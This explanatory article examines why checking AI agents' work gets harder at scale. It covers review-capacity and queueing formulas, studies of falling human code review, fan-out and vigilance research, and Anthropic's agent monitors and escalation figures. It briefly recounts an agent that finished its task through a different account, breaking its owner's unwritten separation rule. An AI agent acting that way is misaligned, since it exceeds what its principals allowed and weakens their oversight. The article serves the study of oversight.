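# Why checking the work of AI agents gets harder as organisations run more of them

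## What does it mean to verify an agent's work, and what changes when there are thousands of agents?

Verifying an AI agent's work means finding out whether the agent did what someone asked and whether it used acceptable means. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as code, search or business software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that traditional software waits for human input, whereas an agent works through a problem, makes decisions and acts on them. A conventional program applies the same rule every time, so a programmer can inspect the rule once and mostly leave it alone. An agent chooses its steps anew each time, so one good result is limited evidence that the next will be good.

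Someone running a single agent can watch it work, but an organisation running thousands has to choose what to check and rely on other software to do much of the checking.

### One invoice, five agents

Suppose a company buys 200 air filters and the supplier sends an invoice for $2,800, or $14 each. Five agents handle it. One extracts the supplier, quantity and price from the invoice, and another finds the matching purchase order. A price agent compares the billed price with the price on the order, an approval agent signs off if it finds no problems, and a payment agent sends the money. This planned sequence is a *workflow*. Each time an invoice goes through the workflow is a *run*, and each action or message within a run, such as a database search or a note from one agent to the next, is a *step*. A company that receives 3,000 invoices a month has one workflow and 3,000 runs a month. All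 the agents the company operates, in accounts or elsewhere, make up its *fleet*.

Suppose the company has two orders from this supplier on file, an expired one at $14 a filter and the current one at $12, and the matching agent picks the expired order. The price agent compares $14 with $14 and finds no difference, the approval agent approves, and the company pays $400 too much.

An *outcome check* tests only the final result. In this case, one payment went to the right supplier for the amount on the invoice, so the run passes. A *process check* tests the steps that led to the result, so a reviewer would look at whether the matched order was still in force. A stricter outcome check that compared the payment with the current contract instead of the invoice would also have caught the error. But the reviewer would first have to find the right contract, which is the job the company gave to the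 matching agent.

Process checks require a record of what the agent did. A *trace* is the stored record of a run: its inputs, messages, tool calls (the requests an agent sends to other software) and results, in order. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, describes a less detailed record. Each stage of the work leaves a document for the next stage, and together the documents show who asked for what, what the agent produced and who approved it. For the filters, such a record would hold the extracted figures, the number of the matched order and the approval. An accountant could see from it that the company used the expired order, but not why. The search may have returned both orders and the agent chose the wrong one, or it may have returned only the old one, in which case the fault lies in the filing system. She would need the full trace to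 tell which happened.

The invoice is an illustration, and there is much less evidence about agents in accounts departments than about agents that write code. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, software engineering accounts for about half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public programming interface, while finance, sales, customer service and e-commerce account for a few percentage points each. A team can also run automated tests on a code change before anyone uses it, and can usually undo the change afterwards, whereas money that has left the account is harder to get back. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, suggests asking for every action how much autonomy the task deserves and what verification would justify it, and keeping autonomy low to limit risk and keep things reversible. By that test,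 the payment stage deserves closer checking than the reading stage, even if the same model does both.

### Testing, checking and monitoring

People use "verification" for several activities that answer different questions, and a company can be good at one of them while neglecting the others.

Testing happens before deployment. The company might give the agents 500 old invoices that its staff have already settled and count the correct results. AI developers do the same on a larger scale with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. One of them, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from succeeding roughly 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish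 one model from another. A high score can justify deploying the agents, but it measures average performance on tasks chosen in advance, not whether the matching agent found the right order this morning.

Checking work means establishing whether an individual finished piece is right. The pieces are obvious with invoices but less obvious in research or software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written research to see whether they understand it. The auditors would ask about each "contribution", a meaningful unit of work for which some person or team is accountable. A contribution is defined by its purpose and effect, not its size, and a single one may consist of hundreds of concurrent agent runs. A reviewer who checked those runs one at a time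 might find each of them acceptable and still not notice that together they failed to produce what anybody wanted.

Monitoring covers all of an organisation's agents while they operate. Anthropic published figures on its own monitoring in September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform passes through an online monitor before execution, usually within seconds, and that a separate offline system reviews the activity afterwards. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the online monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. The offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that these go to further automated review and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones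 para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three measures Anthropic uses to judge its monitoring: coverage, latency and escalation rate. These are roughly how much of the activity the monitors examine, how quickly they examine it, and how much they pass on for further review.

Coverage of 100% does not mean that all the work has been verified. Anthropic built the system to catch misbehaviour, which Mint describes as immediate threats and behaviours that may develop more gradually across multiple agents. The agent that matched the filters to an expired order showed no such behaviour. It searched a database that it had permission to search and returned an order from the right supplier. A monitor looking for threats would probably let every step of that run through, which would be correct for its purpose. *Review coverage*, in the sense that matters for the $400, is the share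 of runs or outputs that someone or something examines for correctness, and it could be close to zero in a fleet with complete monitoring.

### How large the fleets are

Published fleet sizes differ by orders of magnitude, partly because people count different things. The manager of the accounts department, for example, could truthfully report 5, 40 or 15,000. The department has five agents in its inventory. At a busy moment, with 40 invoices in progress and one agent working on each, it has 40 agents running. Over a month of 3,000 invoices, it starts an agent 15,000 times.

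Anthropic's headline figure, according to Raj, is that around 30,000 agents were carrying out research and engineering tasks on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. The count covers only one platform, so the company's total is presumably larger.

In a talk that Fortune (2026) covered in June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days the number is in the thousands or tens of thousands. The count includes sub-agents, which are instances of Claude that Claude Code itself starts and directs, so one person can "manage" thousands of agents without having instructed most of them. Cherny works for the company that sells the product, and his offhand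 number is better evidence of what is possible for an expert user than of what is normal.

The most prominent figure for ordinary large firms is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner (2026), which predicted in April that an average Global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That ten-thousandfold rise is a projection, and the count can include very minor tools. A saved prompt that an employee opens twice a month may count as one agent, and so may a program that runs all night. Reworked quotes an observer who sees the fastest growth "at the margins", where local business areas set up small agents. Some of these duplicate each other. *Double Triple Quadruple Agents* (Landymore) reports that executives at companies including Magnum Ice Cream, the parent of Ben & Jerry's, complained to *The Wall Street Journal* about being overrun by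 redundant agents.

So Gartner's 150,000 agents might well do less in a day than Anthropic's 30,000. The number of runs, and of steps in each run, is a better guide to how much checking a fleet requires than the number of agents.

### Supervision "by exception"

In July 2026 Cherny posted a table called "Steps of AI Adoption", which describes how teams go from using no agents to using very many. Rentier Digital's blog post *What Is Your AI Maturity Level* paraphrases the lower steps. At step 0 teams use AI for nothing important, and at step 1 a person works beside one agent. At step 2 five to ten agents work in parallel, each in its own copy of the code. By step 3 the agents review each other's work and a person handles exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues quote the last step: "Hundreds to thousands of agents run; you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Cherny adds that Claude, rather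 than a person, starts most of those agents. He placed Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

Monitoring by exception means reviewing only the cases that have been flagged as abnormal. If a company checks invoices this way, it pays the unflagged ones without anyone having read them, on the assumption that the checking system would have flagged any problem. By contrast, when a clerk reads every invoice, an unmarked invoice is one she has read and accepted.

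Supervision by exception relies heavily on the checking system. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the month's 3,000 invoices contain an error. An automated checker examines them all, catching 90% of the real errors (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flagging 5% of the correct invoices (its *false-positive rate*). It flags 54 bad invoices and 147 good ones, so staff receive 201 cases, of which just over a quarter are real errors. Six bad invoices go through unseen. If staff tire of false alarms and have the checker tuned to flag less, more will probably go through. Supervision by exception therefore works only if people also regularly examine a share of the unflagged invoices, because otherwise nobody can know how many errors the checker misses.

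The checker also needs a standard for what is abnormal, and someone has to have thought of it beforehand. Rentier Digital describes a person who managed several websites whose accounts had to stay strictly separate, a rule so obvious to him that he never wrote it down. An agent found a more efficient way to finish its task that used a different account. The code was clean and the task was complete, so there was no exception to report. One blogger's story doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is the same as with the expired order, where a rule such as "flag any invoice whose price differs from the order" never fires because the order itself is the wrong one.

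Bodkin and colleagues also criticise Cherny's upper steps for not requiring anyone to verify that a human understands the work. They make the same point about Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, since a task can qualify as AI-led when a human supervises, course-corrects and approves the outputs. Approval can be a check of the outcome alone or something more thorough, depending on how much of the process the approver has followed, which the 26% figure doesn't show.

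### What grows with the fleet

The most visible increase is in volume. Reading the billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August, at one second each, would take more than 1,700 people working full time for a month. Individual runs are also getting longer. TechRadar reports stretches of autonomous work in Claude Code of over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier, and longer runs generally leave longer traces. Researchers who study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems with limited human effort, have worried about output too advanced for experts to follow. Bodkin and colleagues think that quantity threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output reaches that point, and they find signs of this in open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line of code have fallen. This seems right, even when each check is easy. In the invoice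 example, any competent clerk could tell an expired order from a current one, but she can't check every invoice if the company has kept only enough clerks to handle exceptions.

Fleets also grow more varied. An agent that matches invoices, one that summarises contracts and one that answers customers each need a different standard of correctness, and a reviewer who is good at judging one may be unable to judge another. Amr Awadallah, chief executive of the AI vendor Vectara, complains in The Daily Upside's *Agents Gone Wild* that there is no single place to manage agents because each one "is being built in a different way". He has an interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. Anthropic's 30,000 agents share one platform, so the company can put a monitor where every action must pass. A firm whose departments have each built agents with different tools may have no such point and no common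 format for traces. It also has to settle who owns the monitoring.

Dependence between agents is harder to see than volume or variety. If each of the five invoice agents were right 99% of the time, and their errors were independent and never cancelled out, about 95% of runs would be right throughout, leaving about 147 faulty runs a month out of 3,000. Real workflows don't fit these assumptions as neatly, because later agents adopt what earlier ones hand them, including instructions. In most Claude Code sessions, Cherny told Fortune, "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting", so an agent may faithfully carry out a request that was mistaken to begin with. The price agent in the example correctly reported that the two numbers it compared were equal. A reviewer who examined only that agent's work, even on every invoice from the supplier, would find nothing wrong with it, and the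 company would go on paying $14.

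## Why can human reviewers not keep up with the volume?

A person can check only so many pieces of work in a day, and a fleet of agents can produce many times that number. The share that people have time to check, their review coverage, follows from a short formula:

coverage = reviewer hours ÷ (agents × outputs per agent × hours per review)

Reviewers can check every output only if they have at least as many hours as the work requires. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent produces 20 outputs a day, and a person needs six minutes to check one. Checking every output would take 2,000 hours a day. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 80 hours, enough to check 4% of the outputs. Checking them all would take 250 reviewers, or one for every four agents.

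The company that bought the air filters is much better off. Checking its 3,000 invoices a month at six minutes each takes 300 hours, which two full-time clerks could manage. With ten times as many invoices, it would need nearly twenty clerks, and using agents would save it much less money.

Reviewers short of time can also spend less on each item. The ten reviewers could open all 20,000 outputs if they gave each one about 14 seconds, and the company could truthfully report that a person had looked at everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors are costly, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. The argument concerns settings where anyone may submit material, whereas a company can run fewer agents or cap their output. The paper also points out that much AI governance relies on human review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act,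 for example, requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can detect and address anomalies, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that in 14 seconds.

### Delay builds up before capacity runs out

The formula uses daily totals, as if work arrived evenly through the day. Real work arrives in bunches, so queues form even when the reviewer has enough hours in total.

A reviewer's *load* is the share of her working time needed to review the items that arrive. In the simplest queueing model, with a single reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is the average review time divided by (1 − load). If reviews average six minutes, this comes to 12 minutes at 50% load, half an hour at 80% and two hours at 95%. An increase in load from 80% to 95% therefore gives the reviewer about a fifth more work but makes items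 take four times as long on average.

This happens because she can't save idle time for later. If nothing arrives for half an hour in the morning, that time is lost, and when ten items arrive together at eleven, she has only the slack left in her day to catch up. Slack makes up a fifth of her day at 80% load but only a twentieth at 95%. At 100%, the backlog keeps growing. Several reviewers sharing one queue do better than one reviewer at the same load because someone is more likely to be free, but their delays also climb steeply near full capacity. The ten reviewers with 1,000 agents face 25 times the work they can do, so the company must let most outputs through unread or stop the agents.

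Uneven review times make the queue longer. If every review took exactly six minutes, an item would spend an average of 18 minutes in the system at 80% load, instead of 30. If most reviews were quick and a few took hours, with the average still six minutes, it would spend more than 30. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) argue in *Queue & AI* that AI-assisted work tends towards this uneven pattern. In their model, a person checks an AI system's draft, and the errors they miss come back later as extra work for the same team.

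The paper's main example compares doing a task by hand with checking an AI draft. By hand, the task takes an hour on average, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and takes a bit over two more hours to fix, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Despite this lower average, tasks can wait longer in the queue. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the paper's formula gives a wait of about 42 minutes before someone starts on it, against 33 minutes by hand, because the occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. Above roughly three tasks every four hours, the AI route has the shorter queue because the manual team is so close to overload.

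It also suggests that "hours per review" in the coverage formula should include the time spent repairing errors the reviewer misses. Suppose one in every 50 checked outputs contains an error that the six-minute check misses, and each of these errors takes five hours to fix. Each checked output then takes an average of 12 minutes, and if the ten reviewers also do the repairs, they can cover 2% of the fleet's output instead of 4%.

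Bartolucci and Vivo then ask what a sensible reviewer does when the queue grows. She looks briefly at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

When the queue is long, every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so a draft needs a higher chance of being wrong to justify a check. In one of the paper's calculations, risky drafts become more common while the team's capacity and the rate of arrivals stay the same, and this threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. Reviewers would then skip a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, which they would have checked before, even though more of the drafts are now bad.

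The reviewer in this model checks less because each check now adds more to the total cost she is minimising, not because she is careless. Real reviewers also tire and come to over-trust the systems they check, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts among the causes of "oversight saturation", so the model may well understate the problem. However, the model is purely theoretical, uses numbers chosen for illustration, and assumes that a quick look gives a usable estimate of risk. A quick look at the invoice for the filters would not, because the supplier is familiar and the two prices match, so its estimated risk would fall below almost any threshold.

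### One company's pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study cited here of what happens to review when output rises quickly. It follows a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure this by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to code, which a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main version.

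The company gave the researchers its code-review history and the usage logs of its AI coding tools, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers estimated how much AI raised output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after adopting the tools, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the order itself. It relies on the assumption that adopters' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat before they adopted the tools, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

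Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46 at that level of use. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase. Other ways of calculating the average effect of adoption gave increases of 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Developers apparently didn't submit more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

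With more developers also at work, the company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people acting as reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with, and the pull requests were longer. He and colleagues report how the share of pull requests receiving each kind of review changed over the study:

| Kind of review | Before | After |
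|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

If each reviewer had kept reviewing the same number of pull requests, the share with a human review would have dropped to about 43%. It only dropped to 68%, so reviewers must have each reviewed more. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

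The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the volume had tripled, so the number with a comment probably rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. (This is approximate because the baselines differ a little.) Each reviewer seems to have been able to do a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing each month, and the company spread that over three times as many changes. Comments are an imperfect measure of care, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or leave a trivial comment.

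The study also found the delays that queueing theory predicts. It measured the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished. For pull requests that received a written human comment, this was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company had shortened the overall queue by letting more changes skip human review, including through AI review with automatic approval. The people who still wrote comments were no faster than before.

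Reviewers gave AI-written changes no less scrutiny than other changes. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The decline in review affected changes with and without the AI label, and by the end of the study about 90% of all pull requests carried the label.

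### Did quality fall?

If people review less of the code, more faulty code might get through. Some engineers would still end human code review altogether, and this company's figures don't show whether they are right.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence, because a more lenient or automated reviewer could keep it high while the code got worse. A more informative measure is how often developers *revert* (undo) a change after merging it because it causes trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. If reviewers had begun to approve large numbers of obviously broken changes, that share should have risen sharply.

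The researchers also checked whether bug fixes increased. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after merging a change without that label. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were mostly busier overall. The gap of about half a point between the two increases could easily be chance.

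He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would miss a good deal. A bug that nobody has found doesn't lead to a revert or a fix, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Reverts can also become a smaller share simply because the total has grown. The company may have applied its AI label more often to safe changes, and the researchers had no records of incidents or reported bugs. They estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, against 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have cleared up old bugs that nobody had got round to, or new ones that AI had introduced, but the researchers can't tell which from the data.

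The study is decent evidence that quality does not collapse as soon as people stop reading everything. It provides much less evidence about slow damage, which we would expect if reviewers still catch the obvious problems but miss the subtle ones.

Even within software, the findings generalise only to a limited extent. They come from one company that was keen on AI and didn't cap what its engineers could spend on the tools, and He and colleagues regard their productivity estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Their review figures describe what happened at that company over time, while its managers chose to automate review as output rose, and aren't causal estimates. A company that hired more reviewers or limited pull requests could have had different results. The developers also mostly used AI tools under their own names, so nearly every change had a person who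 had requested it. Where agents start other agents, some changes may have no person who requested them.

### Review on public GitHub

GitHub is a website where developers store code and review each other's pull requests, and many AI projects there are public. Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents had left any detectable trace in these projects, with October 2025 to June 2026.

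In the study, 42 accounts merged at least 300 pull requests in one or more quarters. From February 2026 onwards, fewer than 30% of the pull requests merged from these accounts were reviewed by a person other than the author, and by June the share was 20%. It was about 80% for pull requests from other accounts with no detected AI use.

Bodkin and colleagues chose the 42 accounts by volume alone, so the name they gave them, "fleet operators", is not evidence that agents caused the gap. They didn't classify what the accounts submitted or whether AI had written it, and some of it could be routine updates that few people would bother to review. The accounts were also unusual before agents arrived. In early 2024 people reviewed between 44% and 55% of these accounts' pull requests, when the rate for everyone else was already close to 80%. About half of the June 2026 gap therefore already existed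 in early 2024.

The size of the decline since then also depends on how one counts. Part of it comes from projects that were small or absent in 2024. In a constant set of 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the review rate for the high-volume accounts fell to about 40%, rather than 20%. When the researchers weighted each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests, the rate hardly changed, from 45% in January 2024 to 44% in June 2026, with wide margins of error. The fall seems to be concentrated in repositories with many pull requests and few contributors, which is where the capacity formula would predict it, though the data can't rule out other explanations.

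More of the work now comes from the accounts with the least review, which would have tended to lower overall coverage even if every account's review rate had stayed the same. The 42 accounts supplied under 5% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15% in the spring of 2026.

AI authorship itself seems to matter less than volume. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of the remaining accounts' pull requests with detected AI use and 79% of those without. This difference disappears under the contributor weighting. Detection is also incomplete, because many tools leave no mark. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, so the group with no detected AI use must contain some AI-written code.

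A steady review rate can hide a change in the depth of review, much as it did at the company that He studied. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the rate stayed near 80% throughout, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell from about 4 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026. Most of that fall comes from longer pull requests. The totals that Bodkin and colleagues give for lines and comments imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 350 lines to about 600, while the comments on it fell from 1.4 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have always skipped, so attention to the code that people need to read may have fallen less.

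Public projects may not be representative of the companies that run the largest fleets of agents, and the evidence from inside those companies is mostly anecdotal. For example, Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Some evidence points the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked pull requests written by coding agents on public GitHub. In mid-2025, developers merged more than half of these without any human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

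Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agent-written pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, only the developer who had asked the agent for the work examined it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 22%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the developer knows better than anyone what the agent was supposed to do but, having written the instructions, is also the person most likely to share its misunderstanding. For catching errors, it seems safer to treat this as authors checking their own work.

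The studies also disagree about speed. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers on public GitHub merged agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones, but at the company He studied, AI-written changes took longer. The studies covered different projects and tools, and defined "AI-written" differently. The evidence suggests that where output grows much faster than the number of reviewers, people examine a smaller share of it or say less about each line. It is too early to conclude that human review of agents' work is declining everywhere.

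### Work other than software

All of these measurements come from software, and none of the studies gives comparable figures for customer service, insurance claims or finance. Bartolucci and Vivo say their model should apply to customer support, claims and legal review, but they measured none of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a wider gap between research and practice, with most work on human oversight of AI consisting of either conceptual argument or controlled studies with rather artificial checking tasks. The closest parallel comes from *Flow-by-Flow*, which notes that the number of scientific articles was growing faster than the number of active researchers even before generative AI. That suggests pressure on reviewers, but it doesn't measure review, and agents didn't cause the growth.

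The capacity formula and the queueing results should still apply, because they depend only on how much work arrives and how long it takes to check. But the inputs could be very different. A clerk might check a standard invoice in two minutes, while a disputed insurance claim could take an afternoon. Where no automated tests filter out faulty work first, the reviewer has to find the simple errors as well as the difficult ones, so each review is likely to take longer.

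The reassuring figures on reverts call for the most caution, because mistakes in other kinds of work may be harder to notice. A developer who merges a bad change often hears about it when something stops working. A customer who gets a wrong answer may complain. But if an accounts department cut its human review and relied on returned payments to reveal errors, it might see nothing unusual, since a supplier overpaid by $400 has little reason to return the money.

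## How well do people spot errors when they supervise many agents?

A six-minute check is useful only if the person notices what is wrong. Since the Second World War, psychologists and engineers have studied how people miss things they are supposed to be watching for, but mostly in tasks such as monitoring radar displays, screening luggage images and supervising drones. Those tasks only partly resemble reading an agent's code or matching an invoice to an order.

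### How many agents can one person look after?

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to put it right:

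fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes five, one person can supervise up to seven agents, checking the other six while the first one works. But checking seven agents would take up all of that person's time, so a backlog would almost certainly build up. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a person would reach that level with about five agents.

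If one person took a minute to check each of 300 agents, every agent would work unattended for about five hours between checks. Cherny is unlikely to have been checking each of his few hundred agents himself.

Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, working out what it should do, and telling it. They think that understanding the situation, or *context acquisition*, probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the next case for the person, but then she may not know why it chose that one and may need longer to understand it. The software can also choose badly. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a security system shows the guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so in a wind storm he watches trees waving in the car park.

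Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent waits when the person is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it has a problem. If these waits average five minutes, the person in the example can look after four agents instead of seven.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem once they had selected the drone, while drones waited an average of 35 seconds when participants were dealing with another one. Problems that participants hadn't noticed lasted an average of 264 seconds. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the participant wasn't working on anything else, so these delays weren't caused by other work.

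In the harder sessions, counting the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Even management by exception, which was designed to need little attention, had a 36% reduction, the smallest of any display. With it, the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough.

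*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) identifies another reason why both formulas overestimate fan-out. The formulas treat neglect time as a property of the robot, but a person returns to a robot based on how long she thinks it can be left alone. The worse her estimate, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. People could easily misjudge how long to leave AI agents alone, since a run that has gone wrong may look just like one that is going well.

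People can direct much larger groups if they don't deal with the members individually. Oregon State University describes military field exercises in which a single commander deployed more than 100 robotic vehicles by choosing a "play" for them, as a quarterback does, and making small adjustments. But a person can send a hundred vehicles into a mock town this way without noticing that one of them has searched the wrong building. The company's invoice error is the same kind of mistake.

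### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist N. H. Mackworth devised the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported the occasional double step. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Many later experiments found the same decline, known as the *vigilance decrement*.

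Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which reviews 75 years of this research, discusses three explanations. Observers may become worse at telling signals from the background, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop paying attention for a while. False reports often become rarer along with correct ones, which fits growing reluctance, but lapses in attention would produce a similar pattern. The remedy depends on the cause, since a reluctant reviewer needs encouragement to flag doubtful cases, while an inattentive one probably needs a break.

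The evidence is also mixed on whether people's performance declines over time when they watch several things at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment with three displays in which performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

Signals in vigilance experiments also tend to be brief, whereas an invoice stays on the screen until the clerk has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for radiologists, who examine each image for as long as they choose. Mackworth's results therefore seem more relevant to someone watching a live feed of agents' actions than to someone working through a queue of finished work.

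### Rare errors

When people search still images, they miss a larger share of targets if targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in artificial baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

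People may also miss a larger share of rare targets the longer they watch for them. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compared people who saw two targets in each block of just under two minutes with people who saw 16. Over the session, the miss rate rose from 40% to 76% with rare targets but fell from 29% to about 17% with frequent ones. The rare-target figure for any single block is unreliable because each block had only two targets.

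Because of this, an organisation whose agents are improving can overestimate the share of errors its reviewers will catch. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on 1,000 invoices, half of them wrong, and they miss 7% of the errors, or 35 invoices. It then gives them live invoices, of which only 1% are wrong. If they still missed 7% of the errors, fewer than one bad invoice per 1,000 checked would get past them. If they missed 30%, three would. The better agents would still leave the company with far fewer undetected errors than the 35 in the test. But three is more than four times as many as the company would expect from its test results, and it may have relied on those results when deciding to let the agents handle larger payments.

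Under supervision by exception, errors are more common in the flagged work than in the rest. In the earlier example, just over a quarter of the flagged invoices contained errors, so staff reading them would find errors often enough to stay alert. Only about one in 470 of the unflagged invoices was wrong. People are most likely to overlook errors when they are this rare, so if staff check some of the unflagged invoices and find nothing wrong, that is less reassuring than it seems.

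It is uncertain how much of the low-prevalence effect would appear in a review of code or invoices. Someone searching a baggage scan knows what a weapon looks like, while a reviewer may have to follow an argument to see that anything is wrong. Some of the effect may come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep pressing the "absent" key can start pressing it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the effect to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Either could plausibly happen to someone who has already approved 200 correct invoices that day.

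The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the group inserted short bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done, which also increased false alarms. A company could plant known errors among its invoices to help people spot real ones, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't make screening more sensitive than having two people screen.

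### Trusting an agent that is usually right

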